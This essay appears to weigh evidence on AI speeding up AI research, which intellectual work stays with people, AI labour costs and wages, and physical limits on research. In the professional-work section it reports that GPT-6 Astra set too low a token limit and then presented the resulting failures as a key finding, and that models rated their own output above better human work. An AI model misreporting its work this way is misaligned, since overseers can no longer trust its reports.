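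If the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, and only progress on algorithms had accelerated. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that this progress must have become two to three times as fast to account for the doubling. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the work speeds up only by the square root of the increase in labour, so labour must have risen by a factor of four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

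Cotra pictures each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and warns against picturing ten researchers in place of each one. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup by hiring any number of people. Her factor of ten describes faster researchers, so it is not evidence that ten times as many copies would double the pace of progress. The factor also depends on the assumed square root, and the agreement with the staff's own estimate is only a loose check, because people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

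In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist suggests another cause of the speedup, which is training models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained this way. Nobody credited AI researchers with that, because agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models had a similar speedup, but only from late 2025, and the company may have gained later from the same kind of training. Epoch AI also found that three of four capability measures had sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025 than they do now, but its reasons for thinking that AI has since become the main cause are redacted.

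### What the fall in OpenAI's loss measures

Seventeen days after METR's assessment, OpenAI published data on its own progress. A model's pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts unseen text. A fall of 0.1 means the model gives the correct next token about 10% more probability on average. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that better prediction is the main source of AI's progress, and that other methods mostly make use of it.

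*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that, about seven times as fast. Progress in pretraining has clearly accelerated, and it did so while AI was doing more of the research.

But the data don't identify who or what caused the change. The LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model it released around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. If OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the methods people had developed in the meantime and used computing power it already had, the loss would drop steeply without help from AI researchers. The loss fell by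 roughly 0.05 per year on average over the whole four years, and the recent rate is about three times that. A delayed catch-up could explain much of the speedup, though the steep fall has continued through several models.

The loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though its models became far more capable. So even if the loss falls seven times as fast,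 ability may not grow seven times as fast.

The measurement may also have problems. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text from its own code, and Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices show no such break. METR's researchers hypothesize that the measures differ because some models use additional output tokens better than others.

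### More tokens, few more experiments

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026), provides more direct evidence that copies can do research. In the study, AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This shows that agents can find useful methods when they have a measurable target and experiments that need little compute. Both conditions suit large numbers of copies. The result is weaker evidence that agents can choose research directions, where models are less reliable, or run experiments that need a whole data center.

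Ramez Naam, who also doubts that swarms add much ability, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If 1 is the strength at which the loop barely sustains itself, his estimate is between 0.1 and 0.2, whereas Forethought's is above 1. The two estimates are for slightly different loops, but the disagreement is still large.

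In one of Naam's comparisons, researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relationship held in general, a tenfold increase in tokens would raise the number of experiments by only about 25%. This is roughly what one would expect if a shortage of chips, rather than of ideas or code, limited the number of experiments.

Neither the token count nor the number of experiments measures progress, though. Tokens show how much text the agents read and wrote, but some of that text was wasted, and much of it may have been for tasks unrelated to experiments. The number of experiments doesn't show whether they became larger, better designed or more informative. If AI helped researchers pick experiments that were each three times as useful, running 1.6 times as many would produce almost five times the progress. Cotra's argument requires some gain of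 this kind in the usefulness of each experiment, because the researchers at Anthropic seem to have sped up by far more than their computing power grew.

Naam also argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. He wrote in September 2026, before METR and OpenAI published their data, so this argument is now weaker. But a single doubling of the pace is still far from a loop that keeps accelerating by itself. Naam also says that he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

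### Which parts of the loop the evidence supports

The most useful assessment of the new evidence, *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), examines the loop in three steps: how much research labour a better model provides, how much that labour adds to total research effort when computing power is limited, and how much better the next model becomes as a result.

He has become much more confident about the labour. Over the period that METR studied, capability scores rose by about as much as they would have in two years at the earlier pace, and the amount of research labour rose much more than he would have expected from that. He has changed his mind only slightly about total effort. A doubling without faster growth in training compute counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. It doesn't test the view he finds more plausible, that scarce computing power will cap the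 speedup at several times today's pace. METR foresaw no significant bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several potential bottlenecks.

There is still some case for an intelligence explosion even if AI did not cause the faster progress. If inputs such as hiring and computing power for experiments did not speed up either, the same research effort must have produced more than before, which would make the last step of the loop look stronger. Davidson now thinks an intelligence explosion is somewhat more likely than he did before, but he is less confident than Lifland and colleagues and says it "could still go either way".

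In none of these observations did only the number of researchers change. Anthropic's models, methods and computing power all changed together, as did OpenAI's. The observations are therefore much stronger evidence that using AI speeds up research than that adding more copies of the same AI does. They also concern algorithms on existing chips, not the building of new chips and power plants.

Trammell proposes an experiment to test directly how the number of AI agents affects research progress. A developer would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently, and the same amount of time to work on it. Fixing the time would separate the limits of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of a long research program. The results would show at what number additional agents mostly repeat each other's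 work, and repeating the test with better coordination software would show how much the software changes that number. The developer would also have to record how much computing power each group used for experiments, since a larger group with more chips might do better for that reason alone. Using a small model would make the test affordable, but it would leave out months-long training runs and techniques that work only at large scale.

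## Checking which intellectual work would stay with people

Faster research inside AI companies doesn't show how much intellectual work would remain for people elsewhere. That depends partly on what it means for a collective to "dominate" a field. It could mean that the collective produces most of the output, that it gets the best results, or that people can no longer improve the results at all.

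The share of output is easy to measure and easy to misread. Machines may translate 99% of a country's text, most of it emails and product listings, while people still translate the novels. The best results are more informative, but for a fair comparison people and AI have to work on the same problem with similar resources. To find out whether people still improve the results, someone has to compare AI working alone with AI and people working together:

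*contribution of people = result of AI and people together − result of AI alone*

This difference would be close to zero on practically all tasks for a system that met the "human obsolescence" test, which Genewein and colleagues rejected as a definition of superintelligence. The difference is still useful for judging a single field, since it shows whether an employer who wants the best result has any reason to hire people.

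A machine can dominate in one of these senses without dominating in the others. Chess programs get the best results, and even a world champion can rarely improve on their moves, but people still play most of the games that anyone watches.

### Mathematics

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that AI can get the best results in a whole field. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many of the top 100 problems mathematicians and AI have resolved. They resolved 32 in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The most famous recent result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge proved in November with Anthropic's internal Claude models.

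djbinder found no evidence that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by searching. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a similar share, 21%, for the 372 results that OpenAI released in October. OpenAI considers 63% of those problems fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases, and 42% come with a complete Lean proof. The problems include 90 of the 500 that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics.

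These counts cover problems that someone had already stated precisely. They leave out much of what mathematicians do, such as choosing definitions, building theories and deciding which conjectures to pose, and no proof checker can grade that work. Mentions in papers measure attention, which is only loosely related to a problem's value.

The counts also don't show how much people still contribute. djbinder attributes the recent solutions both to AI and to people who used it heavily. OpenAI's October results are closer to a test of AI alone, because nearly all came from a single prompt. But nobody has reported how many of the other 3,600 or so problems the same model could have solved with a mathematician's help.

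Results that AI produces alone can depend heavily on past human work, even in a field that has little use for new human researchers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick he has used several times, which replaces a manifold (a smooth space of any dimension) with an object from another branch of mathematics. He was stunned to find it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thinks could hardly be less related. The model used methods that Sauer and others had published, but it found other problems they could solve without his help.

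### Professional work

Epoch AI tested models on its own office work, which only a demanding colleague can really check. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, analyzing data and planning research projects. Staff graded each output against the standard expected of an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. The top models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

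A score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these outputs if an employee had submitted them, and the models may have earned many of their points on the easier requirements. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

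*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives the results of the next round in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so benchmarks are a poor guide to this kind of work. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better human work. That is a bad sign for a collective in which copies review each other, because they would probably share this preference.

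For now, people contribute a lot to this kind of work. Hong and colleagues say that flawed output can still be helpful, but someone has to find and fix each mistake. That contribution could disappear suddenly, because a model may take over several whole tasks by improving from 95% to 100%, even though improving from 65% to 82% gives it none. This has already happened with making basic charts, which Epoch removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

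Epoch's tasks come from one small organization, while the Remote Labor Index contains 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. In an early test, the best agent completed 2.5% of these projects acceptably, according to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Fable 5.2's gain on this index as large and important, and concludes that the model can do some tasks that no AI could do before.

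Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the same model "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He still finds that the model falls well behind people on parts of many tasks, though simple errors are no longer the main reason. He also notes that computer work is only one part of most jobs, so a model could meet his definition and still be unable to take over a typical job.

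### Judging research

Researchers often say that people will keep the work that needs "taste", the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results. Three studies have tested parts of this ability, with very different outcomes.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs for which they felt strongly about the answer. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). Two scored near chance and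 GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. So the rerun is weak evidence that newer models have become worse at judging proposals, but it gives no sign that they have caught up with people.

TASTE also can't show whether a model has surpassed people, because it measures agreement with them. A model whose judgment was much better than the researchers' would often disagree with them and lose points for it. Baig and colleagues describe evaluating research ideas as a hard-to-verify task. The obvious alternative, carrying out both proposals to see which turns out better, would take far more time and money.

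Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did measure outcomes in *TasteVal*, but for a narrower kind of taste. They chose eight AI research problems and let each model propose experiments in words. A separate coding agent ran the experiments on a single H100 chip and reported the results. The model then decided what to try next, and could continue for up to 40 hours of chip time. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked under the same rules and without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. They used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

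The best expert needed 2.3 times as much chip time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model's average run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The chip-time ratio for the best available model has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Final scores, regardless of chip time, doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and designed them to give quick feedback and clear scores, so the study doesn't show whether models can tell which problems are worth solving. The experts worked without AI, so it also doesn't show whether an expert with Opus 5.5 would do better than Opus 5.5 alone.

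*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing the choice of problems, by comparing the research that AI agents propose with what human researchers published. The agents resembled the research community more in what they read than in what they proposed, and neither newer models nor richer background material closed the gap. Reviewers thought that the proposals with no human counterpart were the least likely to succeed, which suggests that the agents were not simply seeing opportunities that people had missed. But reviewers can misjudge promise. They rated one real paper from 2026 below two AI proposals and guessed that an AI had written the paper.

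### Software

Tests can show that a program works, but not whether anyone needs it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted didn't rise. That is fairly good evidence against a hidden drop in quality, though developers under such an order can raise the count by splitting their work into smaller changes.

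According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law suggests a rough explanation for this gap. Suppose AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and leaves everything else unchanged. If coding is 36% of the work on a release, developers can then release 30% more software. The other 64% would include deciding what to build, reviewing the code, and testing it with users. In that case, AI could write nearly all of the code while people still did most of the remaining work. The downloads also suggest that even a large increase in releases is worth little if users don't want the extra software.

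### How far a quick check explains the pattern

AI does best relative to people on tasks where a program can check the result, as Lean does for proofs and a scoring script does for TasteVal's experiments. This is partly because developers can train a model on millions of attempts at a task if a program grades them, but not if an expert must spend an hour grading each one.

A low success rate is also acceptable when answers are easy to check. OpenAI's model solved about 9% of its 4,000 problems, and those solutions were a historic set of results. But an analyst whose reports were right 9% of the time would be useless, because someone would have to work out which reports to believe.

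But a clear check also makes it easier to see that AI has surpassed people. If a model became better than every expert at judging research proposals, a test such as TASTE would not reveal it, so the evidence that people are still ahead in such work is weaker than it looks. The Epoch results are more convincing because the errors, such as a token limit that was too low, were obvious even without expert judgment.

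Work can also move from one group to the other. When Jaffe and Sherburn found a way to score experimental design, which people had good reason to consider a matter of human judgment, a model outperformed the experts. Companies will want to build similar checks for other work, for example by simulating a factory or recording which past proposals succeeded. Such checks are hardest to build when the results take many years to appear, or when people disagree about what a good result would be. If quick checks are the main reason for AI's lead, people will probably keep their advantage longest in that kind of work.

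### The price of an AI working day

Even where AI does the work as well as a person, an employer may prefer the person if the AI costs more. OpenAI's public price for GPT-6 Astra is $50 per million output tokens. A copy that writes 40 tokens per second for eight hours produces 1.15 million tokens, which cost about $58. A person earns about the same for eight hours at $7.25, the US federal minimum wage introduced in 2009.

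Mowshowitz gives the price of Fable 5.2 as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and customers can pay double to run it 2.5 times as fast.

| Eight hours of work by one copy | Cost |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra at 40 tokens per second, output only | $58 |
| Fable 5.2 at 40 tokens per second, output only | $46 |
| Fable 5.2 at 40 tokens per second, reading 8 tokens for each one it writes | $120 |
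| Fable 5.2 at 100 tokens per second, output only | $230 |

As the third row shows, reading can cost more than writing. Agents reread much of the same text, and companies usually charge less for text that is reread, so the actual cost depends on the job.

The $58 also buys a day of output, which may be more or less than a day of human work. On the software tasks discussed earlier, GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what takes a person a day. At $50 per million tokens, that would cost between $40 and $400.

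The calculation also leaves out failed attempts and supervision. Including them gives

*cost of an accepted result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ share of attempts accepted*

Suppose an attempt costs $58 in tokens, a person earning $60 per hour takes an hour to check it, and half of the attempts are good enough. Each accepted result then costs $236, about four times the token cost of one attempt. If a program can do the checking for almost nothing, the cost falls to about $116.

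Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's October results used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If every failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000, not including the cost of having mathematicians check it. That is still far less than paying a mathematician to spend a year on one problem.

These costs are falling quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite two estimates of how fast the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has dropped since 2023, one of five- to tenfold per year and the other of 13-fold. Even at the slowest of these rates, a $58 working day would cost about $12 after one year and less than 50 cents after three. Employers may save less than that if they switch to newer, more expensive models, but they may not need to switch. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think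 that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2, so for those tasks a person competes with a cheaper model.

### Comparative advantage and the limit on wages

People can keep their jobs even if AI is better at all of them. Suppose an AI copy can write 20 reports or 10 lesson plans in a day, and a person can write one report or 5 lesson plans. A school company needs 5 lesson plans a day and as many reports as it can get. If the copy writes the lesson plans, it spends half its day on them and writes 10 reports in the other half, and the person writes one more, for a total of 11. If the person writes the lesson plans, the copy can write 20 reports. The company gains 9 reports by giving the person the lesson plans, even though the copy is twice as fast at them.

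This is comparative advantage, a standard idea in the economics of trade. It explains why people would still be useful while copies are scarce, but it gives little indication of what they would earn, and copies may not stay scarce. If the company can rent as much of a copy's time as it likes for $58 a day, it can get the 5 lesson plans for $29, so it has no reason to pay a person more than that for a day of the same work. If the price of AI falls fivefold per year, that limit drops to about $6 after one year and 23 cents after three, so the person could still find work but couldn't live on the wage.

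Robin Hanson described this process for brain emulations in *The Age of Em*. When firms can cheaply copy a good worker, competition between copies pushes wages down towards the cost of running another copy. He expected ordinary people to live mostly from investments, so people without investments would be in trouble.

The economist Pascual Restrepo gives a more general version in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computing can eventually do all economically valuable work and that its supply keeps growing. Wages then approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and workers' share of national income approaches zero. Wages need not be tiny, because total income could be enormous, but people's work would hardly matter for growth. This is similar to the human-obsolescence test, except that it considers the effect of people's work on the size of the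 economy instead of the quality of the result.

The limit depends on what else the computing power could do. If using chips to design medicines can earn a great deal, renting them to write lesson plans stays expensive, and a teacher's wage can stay high too. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing faster than the capacity to produce them. As long as that continues, AI labour may remain scarcer than one would expect from its falling technical cost.

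Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, and supplementary work, which isn't. In his model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Before that, people who do bottleneck work could be very well paid. If a million AI copies design bridges and only a licensed engineer can approve them, the engineer's time becomes extremely valuable. Genewein and colleagues point out that such bottlenecks also increase the pressure to automate, so high pay for a task may be a sign that people won't keep it for long.

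His result also requires computing to do all valuable work, including the physical work that language models can't yet do. Until then, people could move into jobs that AI can't do, although competition for those jobs could lower wages there too.

### Work that people want from people

The limit on wages applies only when the customer accepts a copy's work as a substitute for a person's. djbinder points out that professional Go players can keep competing with each other however strong the programs become, since Go is a contest between people. Mathematics is different because it is cumulative. Once somebody has proved a theorem, a later human proof of it adds much less.

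Some mathematicians object to machines doing their work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that a group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release, partly on the grounds that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson dismisses this objection by imagining the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had asked him for his strange new identities.

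Aaronson wants to keep human understanding at the center of mathematics. He is sure that if mathematicians understood the ideas in the 372 results, they could use them for many new things, some of practical value. But he sees a gap in this argument, since people could leave the understanding and the applications to AI too. The only reason left to do the work would then be the wish to understand something oneself. A copy can help someone understand but can't do it for them, just as it can't exercise for them. Such work can stay a profession only if universities and the public will pay people to understand things that machines have already worked out.

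Customers who prefer human work must also be able to recognize it. An audience can see who is playing the piano, but a reader usually can't tell who wrote a report, and the reviewers in *IdeaTaste* mistook a human's paper for an AI's. The preference therefore protects live performance and personal contact better than it protects writing or analysis, unless someone reliable certifies that a person did the work.

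The number of jobs also depends on how many customers one person can serve. Professional Go supports few players, since fans everywhere can watch the same champions. Teachers, therapists and local musicians can each serve only a few people at a time, so a strong preference for human company could keep many more people employed in those jobs than in professional Go.

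## Finding what still needs physical action

Some work will stay with people because customers want a person to do it. Other work may stay with them because it is physical and an AI copy has no body. Even a copy that controls a robot can't make concrete set or cells divide any faster, so the more steps like these a project contains, the less it gains from fast thought.

### Splitting a project into thinking and waiting

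A first estimate counts the two kinds of time separately:

*project time = thinking time ÷ speedup + physical time*

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of thinking and four of clinical trials. If AI does the thinking 50 times as fast, the six years shrink to about six weeks, but the whole project still takes 4.1 years, which is only 2.4 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, with the trials as the serial work.

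| Speedup of thinking | Project time with four years of trials | Project time with two years of trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 8 years |
| 5 times | 5.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 50 times | 4.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 5,000 times | 4.0 years | 2.0 years |

Raising the speedup from 50 to 5,000 saves another six weeks, while halving the length of the trials saves two years.

One can find the physical share of a real project by going through its steps and asking what each would still have to wait for if thinking took no time. Labels such as "thinking" and "trials" are a poor guide. Six years of "thinking" about a drug would include a lot of laboratory work, such as growing cells and dosing animals. If two of those years are lab work, the project takes 6.1 years with AI instead of 4.1. The four years of trials also include time staff spend writing plans, analyzing results and waiting for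 signatures, and AI could shorten some of that.

The formula also assumes that the first drug works. If two candidates fail at the end of their trials and the third succeeds, the project takes more than 12 years even with fast thinking. An AI that picked the right candidate the first time would save eight of those years. Once thinking is fast, improving its quality saves more time than speeding it up further, because better choices remove whole rounds of physical work.

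A four-year delay also doesn't limit how many drugs can be in progress at once. A large collective could start a hundred projects together and finish them all in 4.1 years, provided there were enough patients, clinics and staff for a hundred sets of trials. This would do little in the first four years for someone who is ill now, but it could benefit medicine much more after that.

### Amodei's limiting factors

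An air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, applies the same reasoning to intelligence and asks what would hold a task back if intelligence were plentiful. He lists five factors:

1. The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
2. Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
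3. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead than today's computers in the three-body problem, which concerns three objects moving under each other's gravity.
4. People set constraints, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials, and are slow to change their habits.
5. Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

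He thinks a country of geniuses could still achieve a lot. Of these limits, only the physical laws can't give way. Most are firm only in the short run, and he expects that intelligence "increasingly routes around" them. For example, AI might invent an experiment on cells that replaces a study on live animals, speed up the construction of a bigger particle accelerator, or help make the trial system less bureaucratic.

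For biology, Amodei guesses that powerful AI could speed up discovery at least tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. He is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in that time, but very skeptical of a hundred years in one, even though both average at least a hundred years of progress per year. These views would be consistent if there is a fixed delay, as with the hundred drug projects, because little finishes in the first year, however many experiments are running, and a great deal can finish later.

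His case for the tenfold speedup rests on the history of a few major discoveries, about one a year, which he thinks drive more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

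The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because some of the 25 years were spent waiting for data, the second factor on Amodei's own list. In 2005, biologists compared the DNA between the CRISPR repeats with known virus sequences and worked out that it came from viruses. They could do this only because others had sequenced enough viruses by then. A million clever biologists in 1990 might have saved much of the 25 years, but they would also have needed sequencing machines.

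### An enzyme found in a day

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. In a single brief, Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went.

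The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input. The agents found about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to review. The discovery came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". The agent then worked out how many repeats there were and looked for anything similar among known systems and in published papers. Only after that did it write up the find.

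The roughly 950 agents often mentioned in news reports were sessions, which probably didn't all run at once. They used 215.6 million tokens in total. If these were all output, 70 copies writing nonstop at 40 tokens per second could have produced them in the time the search took, while one copy would have needed two months. Running copies in parallel therefore made the search much faster, as expected for a task that splits into thousands of separate comparisons.

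The system, called ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene, and 3 to 21 copies of a short DNA repeat. In laboratory tests, Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. They had not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those RNAs. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does, according to Hunt (2026) in *Anthropic's announcement of a 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here's why*.

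A DNA database contains sequences but only indirect clues about what they do. To find out, someone has to make the enzyme, put it into bacteria, expose them to viruses and see what changes. AI can suggest which experiments to try first, but the bacteria still need time to grow. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) explains that the company had to build its own laboratory to work this way. Anthropic formed the research group in the spring, so the 21.5 hours of searching were a small part of the months before the announcement.

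This is less of a problem for protein design. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, the models had up to 48 hours and 12,500 hours of H100 time to design proteins that bind to chosen targets. A laboratory still has to make each protein and measure whether it binds, but it can test many designs in parallel and knows in advance what to measure. Finding an enzyme's unknown function, by contrast, may take many experiments in a row.

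### Who guided the search

Biologists also disagree about how much of the discovery was Claude's own. In *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, Bassi (2026) calls the work a major advance because the AI made the discovery mostly on its own. Anthropic says its scientists gave "only high-level direction".

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't access them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on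 its own?* (2026), which first appeared in The New York Times.

Even by Anthropic's account, people made some important choices. The brief named the type of enzyme and the database, and people decided which of the 19 reports to follow up in the laboratory. Naming a promising type of enzyme can save months of searching in the wrong place, so "high-level direction" may matter a lot. The best evidence of how much people steered the agents would be the exact wording of the brief and the records of the agents' sessions. But the dispute is about who deserves credit for the idea, and in both versions people did the laboratory work.

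### A drug trial that takes years

Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, is further along. Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the protein that the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In a Phase 2a trial with 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained a little lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost some. Phase 3 is normally the last and largest stage of testing before approval. For a drug like this, Phase 3 and official review could together take roughly three to four years.

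Only part of that time comes from biology. Lung scarring usually worsens slowly, so trials of drugs for it typically follow each patient for about a year to see whether the decline slows. Faster thinking can't shorten that year. The other two or three years go largely to finding patients, who join at different times, and to analysis and official review. AI could speed up some of these steps, and institutions could choose to change others.

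Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, and that they can go much faster when a drug works very well. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would arguably have been enough. His argument has statistical support, because the number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of the benefit's size. A trial of a drug that helps twice as much needs only about a quarter as many patients. If AI designs much better drugs, their trials could be smaller and recruit patients sooner.

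Safety testing is harder to speed up. If a side effect strikes one patient in a thousand, a trial needs about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance that it appears at least once, no matter how effective the drug is. A harm that takes five years to develop won't appear in a one-year trial, even with many more patients. A good enough simulation of the human body could replace some of this testing, but researchers would first have to compare its predictions with what happens to real patients.

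### From directed workers to robot factories

If AI generates far more designs and experiments, someone or something has to carry them out. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe three stages through which physical production could speed up:

1. AI directs human workers. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.
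2. Robots and automated factories build more robots and factories without human labor. With present-day physical technology, they could double in number about once a year.
3. Machines on the scale of molecules build things almost atom by atom. They might eventually copy themselves within days or weeks.

The first stage needs no new robots. A worker could wear a camera and an earpiece while a copy of the AI explains how to install a pump or run a test. Amodei imagines something similar for research, where AI tells people which experiments to run, as the head of a laboratory does with graduate students.

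Better instructions alone are unlikely to produce a tenfold gain. If a builder loses 40% of each day to waiting, mistakes and unclear plans, perfect guidance raises output by two thirds. The rest would have to come from better tools and designs, from machines that run day and night, and from office workers who move to physical jobs after AI takes over their old ones.

In the second stage, the speed depends on how quickly machines can produce their own replacements and additions:

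*growth rate = new machinery built per year ÷ existing machinery − rate of wear*

Suppose a fully automated industry owns $100 billion of machinery, counting everything from mines to robot factories. Each year it builds $80 billion of new machinery and $10 billion wears out, so its stock grows at a rate of 70%. If new machines start work immediately, the stock doubles in about a year. If each machine takes a year to build and install, doubling takes 1.6 years. With no delay but half the output going to consumers, it takes 2.3 years. The doubling time therefore depends on construction times and on how much of the output goes to consumers, as well as on how productive the machines are.

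Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates from US industry data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. He uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to calculate how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if labor were free. He discusses this method in an interview with Forethought. He gets about the same rate even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation, and he doesn't consider scarce raw materials a hard barrier. But the calculation assumes free labor, so it doesn't show when machines will be able to do all the work.

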